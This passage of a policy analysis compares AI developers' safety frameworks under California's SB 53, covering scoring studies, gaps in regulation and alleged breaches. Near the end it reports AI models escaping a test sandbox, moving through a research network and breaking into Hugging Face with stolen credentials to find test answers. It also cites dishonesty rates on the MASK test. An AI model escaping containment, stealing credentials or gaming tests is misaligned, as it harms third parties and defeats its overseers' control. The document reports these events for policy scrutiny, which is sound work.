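Much of that best practice comes from late adopters. Amazon has the highest score for protecting model weights, at 74%. G42 gets 90% each for its management risk committee and its promise of annual external audits. Naver gets 90% for leaving final decisions to the board or its risk committee, and NVIDIA gets 75% for regular safety drills. xAI published the most concrete account, in five steps, of how an AI model might help someone develop a biological weapon. These companies score badly overall because each is strong in only a few areas.

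The gap between typical and best practice is widest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the combined best is 75%. If a law required every large developer to copy the best existing governance, each requirement would be something at least one company has already promised. SB 53 doesn't go that far, because it leaves internal governance to the company.

Copying other companies' best practices would help less with risk analysis, where a company that adopted all of them would still score only 39%. Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A legal minimum based on industry practice wouldn't fix this, because the industry doesn't have a method to copy.

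The 54% figure is probably a little too high, because picking the best of twelve scores also picks up the scorers' mistakes. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on some criterion, and each has a 10% chance of receiving 50% by mistake. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72%

On average, the best score on that criterion would then be about 43% instead of 25%. Two more researchers reviewed every score for consistency, which should make such errors rarer. Cost is a harder problem, because no company has shown that it can run Amazon's security, G42's audits and OpenAI's testing at once.

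### A baseline from before the law

Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026, after SB 53 took effect, but the revision doesn't score any document written to comply with the law. For Anthropic, they assessed version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. They knew of the company's compliance framework but considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

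The scorers quote xAI's threshold of "more than one hundred deaths", which appears in its August 2025 framework but not in its December one. They also criticise Meta's "uniquely enable" standard, which the company relaxed in April 2026.

xAI's December additions would probably have earned it very little. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 0% for protecting model weights because it mentioned only "appropriate information security standards". The specific protections that xAI listed in December should be worth something. But safeguards count for a quarter of the total. If the additions had doubled xAI's 5% for treatment, its overall score would have risen from 16% to about 17%.

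The study is most useful as a baseline. The researchers published a reason for each of their 780 scores and intend to keep the method fixed, so anyone could apply it to the 2026 frameworks and see which criteria had different scores.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers for its Summer 2026 index. The panel included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The experts graded six areas of safety practice, including safety frameworks, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Not every expert graded every area.

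In the table, "risk assessment" is a separate area covering the tests a company has run on its current models, regardless of what it promised in its framework. The overall grades combine all six areas.

| Developer | Framework that reviewers saw | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary policy, April 2026, and compliance framework, March 2026 | B- | C+ | C+ | C+ |
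| OpenAI | Voluntary framework, April 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | April 2026 | C- | D+ | D | D+ |
| xAI | August 2025 | D | D- | D | F |
| Z.ai | None | D- | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | D- | F | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | F | F | D | F |
| Mistral | None | F | F | Not graded | F |

The index isn't fully independent of the SaferAI study. The institute's own panel did the grading, but the institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Among the five companies with frameworks that both assessed, both ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. Their agreement would be stronger support for that ranking if the scorers had started from separate evidence.

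#### Why the reviewers graded as they did

The evidence summarised in each company's grading sheet explains most of the framework grades. Anthropic earned credit for detailed thresholds, a named officer and a roughly annual outside check that it follows its own procedures. But one reviewer said its retreat from the promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety. Google doesn't identify who makes the final decision, and its framework has no audit.

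Reviewers praised Meta's account of how disasters could happen but objected that it gives no thresholds for deciding when a model's chemical or biological knowledge becomes dangerous. Meta does give example refusal rates for safeguards against biological misuse, so the objection applies more to how it measures danger than to how it measures protection. Meta's framework also has no audit and gives the board no stated power over releases.

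xAI set out the steps towards a biological weapon but offered no similar analysis for other risks. It listed safeguards without connecting them to its thresholds, and it named no adviser, auditor or oversight body.

The lowest grades are harder to interpret. An F is supposed to mean that a company has no credible framework, yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published none and each received a D-. Reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and for signing a set of Chinese industry commitments. xAI, which does have a framework, received a D, one step higher. A reader who saw only the letters might conclude that xAI's framework was nearly worthless, or that the Chinese companies had frameworks of their own.

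### Whether late adopters rose after SB 53

The Future of Life Institute published the Winter 2025 edition of its index in December, weeks before SB 53 took effect. Meta and xAI are the only late adopters in the index. Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

Meta was the only company whose overall grade improved, which is consistent with the idea that the law helped. Reviewers had Meta's revised framework, which borrows several phrases from state law, and they noted that it treats risks more fully. They also noted that Meta had run more tests, internally and with outsiders, so the framework alone doesn't explain the improvement.

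xAI's fall doesn't show that the law failed, because the sheets describe the framework of August 2025. xAI had replaced it on 30 December, five months before the evidence closed. The audits and reviews in the new text would have answered some of the criticisms, but it still doesn't name anyone who can refuse a release, so a much better grade seems unlikely.

Other matters lowered xAI's overall grade. The institute had added indicators for major safety incidents and military use, and xAI failed the area that contains them. Reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of people, including minors. xAI also did not return the institute's survey, for the first time since the first edition.

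The sheets cover legal documents unevenly. They include Anthropic's compliance framework but not the one OpenAI announced six days before the evidence cutoff. Anthropic, an early adopter, was therefore the only company whose dedicated compliance document reached the reviewers.

### A judgment about xAI, checked against its text

According to the index's summary of xAI, the company's thresholds are effectively non-binding because "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions".

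In the August framework that the reviewers had, xAI calls both its limits "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". One limit covers answers to restricted questions, and the other covers dishonesty in the MASK test. Both are plainly conditions for releasing a model. Even AI Lab Watch, a much harsher critic, quoted the MASK limit as a deployment criterion. The institute's own grading sheet describes xAI's deployment as "gated by benchmark-linked thresholds", which is hard to reconcile with the summary.

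The reviewers are right that xAI didn't specify who compares the results with the limits, what happens to a model that fails, or whether staff must fix and retest it. xAI had tied its thresholds to deployment, but its exception for releases with large enough benefits allowed it to deploy a model that missed them.

Some evidence suggests that xAI kept using one of the tests. Its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (April 2026) describes measuring deception with a modified version of MASK. The framework's limit refers simply to MASK, so outsiders would need to know how much the modifications change the scores before comparing a result with the limit.

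By the end of June, the criticism needed revising because xAI had made its evaluations "a precondition for release". That is a better promise, but outsiders have less to check it against because the two public numbers are gone and the final decision rests on an overall judgment of the evidence.

Stelling and colleagues seem to have given xAI too little credit for its limit of 1 in 20 restricted questions. They write that no company specifies a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, and give none of them more than 10% on that criterion. But xAI's limit is measurable and applies to the model with its safeguards in place. They may have counted it elsewhere, or discounted it because of the exception for benefits. Either way, scorers should give a company credit for publishing a number and a separate, possibly much lower, mark for how strict that number is.

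### How much weight the scores can bear

A detailed scoring guide reduces disagreement but doesn't remove it. Stelling and colleagues gave four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, 50% for their policies on halting development. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" of a model at its highest danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards, while xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. The researchers call xAI's commitment heavily hedged, and hedging lowers a score under their rules, so a different team could reasonably have scored the two companies further apart.

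The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers more discretion and then converts their judgments into a letter grade. A C is 2.0 and a C+ is 2.3. OpenAI averaged 2.28, which appears as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text below it, so whether its grade appears to have fallen since the winter depends on which letter is used. xAI averaged 0.65 and received an overall F, while 0.7 would have been a D-.

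With so few graders, one reviewer can change a company's letter grade. Suppose three of five reviewers give a company a D (1.0) and two give it an F (0). The average is 0.6, which is an F. If one of the two who gave an F gives a D instead, the average rises to 0.8 and the company gets a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed or disagreed sharply.

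A one-step difference in grade between two companies, or between two editions of the index, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between Anthropic's B- and xAI's D is large enough to take seriously, especially as the SaferAI study found a similar one. The index offers little evidence on whether SB 53 raised standards, because it covers only two late adopters, and one of them was graded on a framework it had already replaced. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA aren't in the index.

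### Promises and practice

Both exercises mainly measure what companies have written. Stelling and colleagues looked only for the presence of commitments, so a company could score well even if its thresholds were far too lenient. They also took every commitment at face value. They illustrate the risk with xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing its test results. Conversely, a company with careful staff but a thin document would score badly.

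Scores are also harder to interpret once a law makes promises enforceable, because a change in score after 2026 could reflect legal drafting more than safety. If a company responds to the law by replacing a firm number with a general statement, its score should fall even if it tests its models exactly as before. If it adds a heading for every item on California's list, its score may rise even if its staff do nothing differently.

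The index's risk assessment grades come closer to measuring what developers do. If the law produces only paperwork, late adopters' grades for their safety frameworks should rise faster than their grades for risk assessment. A single edition can't show whether that is happening. In the Summer 2026 edition, Meta and xAI each score one step higher for their frameworks than for risk assessment, but so does Anthropic, which was not a late adopter. Reviewers described "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. They found that Meta was testing more than before but still not for manipulation.

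Even these grades rely on what companies disclose. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish the details.

None of this establishes whether a good framework makes a disaster less likely. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the frameworks' effectiveness in practice as uncertain. That uncertainty will be hard to remove, because disasters are rare enough that a developer with a poor framework may go years without one, and outsiders seldom learn when a safeguard has prevented harm. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the safety benefit of closing the gap to 54% depends on the assumption that better frameworks go with lower risk. The assumption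 is reasonable, but no one has yet tested it.

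## Developers that still have no framework

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai still had no public safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. xAI, Microsoft and Meta published revised frameworks between December 2025 and April 2026. We would expect this pattern if companies write these documents mainly because a statute compels them to.

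The comparison is rough, though. The two groups already differed greatly before SB 53, since xAI, Microsoft and Meta had frameworks by February 2025 and the other four had none. Three of those four are Chinese and answer to regulators who ask for different documents. Mistral is French, so it must follow EU rules, and it is far smaller than Meta or Microsoft.

All four companies also release model weights for anyone to download. Once a model runs on somebody else's computers, its developer can't filter requests or suspend accounts. A framework for an open model therefore depends heavily on the developer's promise to withhold the weights if tests go badly. Withholding them would hurt the business of a company that competes through open releases, but such a promise is possible, since Meta's framework covers open releases too.

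### Mistral's position under EU law

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral among 21 companies that have signed all three chapters of the EU Code. None of the five Chinese developers discussed below is on the list.

Signing doesn't by itself oblige a company to write a framework, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. IBM has also signed, as have several small firms that probably have no model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

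Mistral probably does have one. In October 2026 it launched Mistral Large 4, a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. No compute figure is known, but the hardware gives a rough idea. If each chip managed 10^15 useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, the cluster would perform

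3,800 × 10^15 = 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second

At that rate, it would pass 10^25 operations in about 30 days and 10^26 in about 305 days. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve both times. Large 4 is probably above the European threshold, since a company is unlikely to train its flagship model for less than a month, but probably below the American one. The formula based on parameters supports the same conclusion. Mistral would have needed about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25, an ordinary amount for a model of this kind, but an unusually large 340 trillion to reach 10^26.

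Two possible exemptions don't help Mistral. The AI Act relieves open models of some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. It also gives older models until August 2027 to comply, but new models have had to comply since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

If the compute estimate is right, Mistral should have had a framework in place when it launched Large 4. It is not publicly known whether Mistral has sent one to the EU AI Office. The company is not known to have published one since the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

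Mistral has published some safety information. Before releasing the weights of its Large 4 model, it let cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities test a version with reduced moderation. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the release to 29 October. Mistral reported that day that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public test sets, compared with 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

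Like xAI's former criterion, this figure measures only how often the model answers. Mistral doesn't specify a level of cyber capability at which it would have withheld the weights. Such a threshold matters for this model because Mistral says it ranks among the world's top five on an independent cybersecurity index.

Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismissed the American debate on AI safety as a cover for his rivals' negligence and said Mistral would not slow down.

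### Complying in private

A developer can do everything the EU asks and still appear to the public to have no framework, because the Code has signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and often doesn't require even a public summary. A developer can likewise appear to have no model reports, which resemble system cards and go to the AI Office before or at release, as a speaker explains in *The EU Code of Practice*, a FAR.AI talk.

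An outsider therefore can't tell whether Mistral has given the AI Office a detailed framework, a poor one or nothing. The reviewers who gave Mistral's framework an F were grading what it had published, so the F is a fair grade for transparency but weaker evidence about what Mistral's staff do.

The Code does not stop a company from publishing more. OpenAI published a summary of the framework it gives the AI Office, and Mistral could do the same.

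Since August, the AI Office has been able to obtain information that outsiders can't, by demanding documents and running its own evaluations, and to request corrective measures. Martino Lena (2026) describes these powers in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* but doubts that the access is enough, because providers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and no rule makes them disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would leave companies free to choose but let others see what they had chosen.

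The Commission could more simply settle part of the question about Mistral by publishing its list of models with systemic risk, as the AI Act requires. If Large 4 were on it, the public would know that Mistral owed a framework, but not what the framework said.

### Why the state laws miss the Chinese developers

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax fall outside the American state laws mainly because their models take so little computing to train. The table gives estimates of training compute, from the usual formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens), for models whose developers have released the figures.

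| Developer | Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% |
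| MiniMax | M2 (2025) | 10 billion | Undisclosed | Below 10^25 (inferred) | Below 10% |

All of these models are also below the EU's threshold of 10^25, although heavy reinforcement learning could have taken GLM-5 close to it. The companies have since released stronger models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which may well be above that threshold. To reach the American threshold, Z.ai would need about 15 times the compute that the formula gives for GLM-5, and Moonshot would need about 33 times the compute that it gives for Kimi K2.

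Alibaba is the least certain case. It keeps its largest Qwen models closed and doesn't disclose how many active parameters they have. A model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations, far more than any open Qwen model has. But Alibaba can afford such a run, and its group revenue of well over $100 billion already meets California's revenue threshold, so the state would require a framework once Alibaba crossed the compute threshold.

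For the others, revenue is a second obstacle. Z.ai and MiniMax had sales far below $500 million in 2025, and Moonshot probably did too. DeepSeek doesn't publish accounts, and its total would probably include any revenue from High-Flyer, a hedge fund with the same founder.

Jurisdiction matters only after a company passes both tests. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign developers, but a California court would need the developer to have a sufficient connection with the state. Selling access to Californian customers would probably be enough, but posting weights on a public website might not be. Even if California's Attorney General won, collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult. Alibaba would find a judgment harder to ignore because its shares trade in New York.

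When an American company fine-tunes a Chinese open model, SB 53 seems to count only the computing power the American company used. Both companies could therefore stay below the law's threshold, and neither would be required to have a safety framework for the finished model.

### What China asks for instead

China's binding rules concentrate on content, privacy and labelling. The Interim Measures, its main regulation on generative AI, require many public chatbots to pass a government security assessment. They also bar providers from collecting unnecessary personal information, according to the Future of Life Institute. A national labelling standard requires hidden metadata in AI-generated files and visible marks on AI-generated material that could mislead people. None of these rules requires developers to set thresholds for biological or cyber capabilities.

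The documents that deal with catastrophic risk are voluntary. A risk management standard lists loss of control and the misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction among the risk sources an organisation should recognise. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government guidance document, calls for strict control and full traceability to prevent anyone from using advanced AI to build large-scale lethal weapons.

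The nearest equivalent to the Seoul promises is a set of industry commitments published in 2024 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed them. In the Future of Life Institute's translation, signatories promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines", explain how they identify and reduce risks, run regular penetration tests, and strengthen their assessment of misuse in frontier fields.

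A company that did all of this and wrote it down would have something close to a safety framework. The three signatories haven't published such a document. What they have released is more scattered:

- DeepSeek included safety test results in its 2025 article in *Nature* on the R1 model.
- Alibaba discloses more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and it has one safety team for the Qwen models and another for the wider company.
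- Z.ai answered the institute's survey, and said in it that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Reviewers credited it with useful preparations for incidents but called its reliance on government guidance "complete passivity".

The institute didn't grade the other two companies. Moonshot reported some red-teaming results in its technical paper on Kimi K2. MiniMax, like Z.ai, had still not kept its Seoul promise when METR checked at the end of 2025.

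Chinese regulators may know more than the public does, since developers send their security assessments to the government. But those assessments cover content, so there is less reason to suspect an unpublished full framework than in Mistral's case.

### American laboratories with money and few sales

Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI had each raised at least $2 billion by late 2025. That would pay for the computing for about 14 training runs of 10^26 operations, at about $140 million per run. In December 2025, none of the three was on METR's list of companies with a framework, and none is known to have published one since. Inflection AI, which unlike those three signed the Seoul commitments, hasn't published one either, but it turned to business customers after Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024 and is unlikely to be near the threshold.

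If one of these laboratories crossed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold, it would have only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, such as publishing a transparency report when it released the model. Safe Superintelligence began in 2024 with a plan to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company that followed this plan could train increasingly large models for years without having to publish even a transparency report.

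| Developer | Compute above 10^26? | 2025 revenue above $500 million? | What would bring it under SB 53's framework duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Probably not | Yes | One large enough training run |
| Mistral | Probably not | Probably not | A much larger run and more sales |
| DeepSeek | Probably not | Undisclosed | A much larger run, and perhaps more sales |
| Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | Probably not | No, or probably not | A much larger run and more sales |
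| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | No | Sales, and possibly a larger run |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI | Undisclosed | Probably not | More sales, and possibly a larger run |

The American laboratories could also come under the duty by being acquired. If a large technology company bought one that had already crossed the compute threshold, the buyer's revenue would count, and the laboratory would need a framework, perhaps immediately.

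### A voluntary route below the frontier

METR's template for developers below the frontier has them run the costly hazard tests only on models that do well on inexpensive general tests. This addresses a reasonable objection that a company behind the leaders might raise, that it can't afford OpenAI's testing programme and doesn't need it.

Suppose that the inexpensive tests cost $5,000 per model, a full study with human novices costs $500,000, and a company releases eight models a year. Studying all eight would cost $4 million. If only one does well enough to need the study, the bill is

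8 × $5,000 + $500,000 = $540,000

The saving depends on the first tests catching every model that matters. General ability is an imperfect guide, because a developer can train a model hard in one field and leave it average elsewhere. Mistral's Large 4, for example, solves 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of security challenges, even though graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to it 78% of the time in a blind coding comparison that Mistral published. Mistral would need to go straight to the hazard tests for cyberattacks, and a template for companies below the frontier would suit it only in other fields.

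METR calls its template illustrative, doesn't recommend using it as it stands, and offers to help laboratories that want to write their own. No developer without a framework is known to have used it. Most of the cost of a framework comes from running the tests, so a free template saves little.

Governments are also trying another joint pledge. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Mistral and Z.ai signed those in 2024 and still haven't published the safety frameworks they promised, so another signature from either company would be weak evidence that it will publish one.

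### Whether the law misses the developers that most need it

The objection is that companies with detailed frameworks now have a legal duty to publish them, while companies with none have no such duty in America. Some test results support this objection. On HarmBench, which measures how well a model resists harmful requests, the Future of Life Institute gives scores between 0.87 and 0.99 for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Z.ai scores 0.80, DeepSeek 0.68 and Mistral 0.47. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a similar result for models acting as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

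Alibaba is an exception because it has no framework but scores 0.99 on HarmBench, the same as OpenAI. Refusing harmful requests is also different from having a plan for catastrophic risks, so these results show which models are easiest to misuse but are little help in judging which could do the most damage.

Defenders of the thresholds reply that the law should start with the models that can do the most damage, since a small company whose model writes offensive jokes doesn't need a plan for catastrophes. Anthropic's Mythos model gave them a strong case in 2026. It found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 53 covers Anthropic.

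The reply works best for dangers that appear first at the frontier, such as a model that evades its developer's control or automates AI research. It works less well for misuse, because an attacker will choose whichever available model helps him most. Suppose the best closed model would give an amateur a 20% chance of carrying out some attack, but its safeguards cut that to 1%. A weaker open model would give him a 5% chance once he removes its refusals. He will use the open model, and even a good framework for the closed model won't stop him.

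Mistral advertises that Large 4 will reproduce real software vulnerabilities on a test where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse. Mistral argues, fairly, that defenders need this ability because fixing a flaw often starts with proving that it exists, but attackers can download the same weights.

Lowering California's compute threshold to the European level would probably cover the training run for Mistral's Large 4, but the law would require Mistral to have a framework only if its revenue also passed $500 million. The state would still have to enforce its law against DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are in China. Any open model needs a framework before its release, because a later rule can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

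## What companies did after publishing

No late adopter is known to have delayed a release, withheld a model or paid a penalty because of SB 53. Most accusations that a company broke its own framework concern early adopters. The clearest one against a late adopter, xAI, dates from four months before the law took effect. California has sued OpenAI over its safety practices, but under older laws.

### xAI's honesty limit

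In August 2025 xAI promised to deploy a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it works as an agent, as coding models often do.

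xAI's framework had no exception for coding models. It did allow a release whose expected benefits outweighed the risk that a benchmark had identified, but to use that exception xAI would have had to weigh the two, not declare the test irrelevant. The complaint had no known consequence. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the Seoul commitments assigned nobody to hear complaints.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, which Gallagher places just below the limit. (She calls it an honesty rate, but it must be a dishonesty rate if it met the limit.) A margin of one point is too small to mean much. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a model that really lied 51% of the time would still score below 50% in about a quarter of attempts.

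xAI kept the limit in its December 2025 framework, so for the first half of 2026 a release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have broken California law. The June 2026 framework has no such number. If it replaced the December text, a watchdog that found another model with a score of 71.9% would have no public promise to compare it with.

### Transparency reports from xAI and Meta

It is unclear whether xAI and Meta published a complete SB 53 transparency report with every major model of 2026, or how promptly they did so. xAI published a model card for at least one release, Grok 4.20, and the card shows that xAI ran a modified version of MASK.

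That model card is weak evidence of the law's influence. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, but MASK results for two later xAI models were public before SB 53 took effect, so the company had begun to disclose more before the law required it to.

A missing report would also have different legal consequences for xAI and Meta. xAI wrote in its December framework only that it "may" share test results, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the statute's own reporting duty. Meta promised a preparedness report with each frontier release, so failing to publish one for a model the law covers could breach both the statute and its own framework.

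Meta has disclosed at least one failure the law did not require it to report. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Meta and Anthropic reported similar breakouts within days, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Meta had added loss of control to its framework in April, so its staff may have been better prepared to recognise such an event. But OpenAI's announcement had just made these breakouts front-page news, and given the timing, that probably did more to prompt Meta's disclosure.

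xAI reacted very differently to two Californian disclosure laws. On 29 December 2025, the day before it dated its framework for SB 53, it sued to block a law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It nevertheless attached a disclosure under that law to the framework. The disclosure reveals little: the data includes public internet material, user data and synthetic data, and amounts to "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens".

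xAI is not known to have challenged SB 53 in court. It had less reason to, because the act lets a company redact trade secrets and decide for itself how strict its framework will be.

### The lawsuits over Grok's images

The most serious legal action against xAI concerns harm that its framework doesn't have to cover. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI over sexualized images that Grok made of real people, including children, without their consent. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) describes allegations that executives removed standard safeguards to attract users and then falsely assured the public that Grok had strong protections. The suits cite a study that counted about 3 million sexualized images in eight days, 23,000 of them showing children.

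The two states want injunctions, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits. SpaceX and X did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In January, California Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened his own investigation into similar allegations.

The Record reports no claim under a frontier AI law. SB 53 would be a poor basis for one because such images don't meet its definition of catastrophic risk, and a false assurance about them would normally fall outside its ban on misleading statements. xAI could lose both cases even if it fully complied with its framework.

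### OpenAI's coding model

The early adopters provide a comparison because they had the most practice following a framework. One of them was the first company accused of breaking SB 53.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The company treated it as its first model with High cybersecurity capability, "activating the associated safeguards", although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project said those safeguards should have included protections against misalignment, in which a model deceives its overseers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. It said OpenAI had released the model without these protections.

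OpenAI answered that the framework required these protections only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53 but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model.

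Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher writes that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same view. Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no action over the release is known.

What a prosecutor would have to prove depends heavily on how the disputed wording is read. On the critics' reading, the state need only show that OpenAI classed the model as High and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI has more or less conceded the classification. On OpenAI's reading, the state must also show that the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI says no definitive test for that exists. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already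 led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof to one model. It cautiously assumed High cyber capability without definitive evidence, but for autonomy it treated the lack of a demonstration as enough reason to leave the safeguards out. Anthropic faced a similar temptation, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its original policy. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

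No court is known to have decided how to read an unclear safety framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract. Until a court rules on the question, loose wording gives a company a better defence than precise wording. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

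### The missing risk tiers

The watchdog's second complaint depends much less on interpretation. OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document it published in May, to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each danger.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the system cards gives a tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

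OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It said the legal document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the voluntary framework and rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

This reply covers part of the complaint. For biological risks to novices, "Tier 2" in the legal document and "High" in the voluntary framework are defined in the same words, so a reader can translate one rating into the other, and OpenAI could argue that publishing both would add nothing. But the voluntary framework has no rating to translate for harmful manipulation or for loss of control, which had just occurred at Hugging Face.

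OpenAI's published replies don't make clear whether it assigned the tiers internally without publishing them or never assigned them. If it did assign them, it kept its promise to assess the models, but the state could still ask why the results were missing from its transparency reports, which must summarise risk assessments. If it never assigned them, it didn't follow its framework.

Even a complete victory for the state would cost OpenAI little. At the maximum of $1 million per violation, three releases would come to $3 million. Counting each of the four missing tiers separately would give

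3 releases × 4 tiers × $1 million = $12 million

which is at most 0.12% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. A finding that the company had broken its own safety rules might do more damage than the fine.

### Google's unannounced model

Google promised to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

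When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the public had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro during that week, while Google cited tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

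If she is right, Google probably did test the model, and its failure was in disclosure. The framework doesn't define a "material increase", but it is hard to argue that a near-tripling of a score isn't one. No regulator is known to have acted on the case.

### Enforcement so far

No public enforcement action under SB 53 is known. The closest is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Bonta filed on 16 November 2026.

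The suit is mainly about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting that environment to the outside, moved through OpenAI's research network and got online. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in with stolen credentials. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

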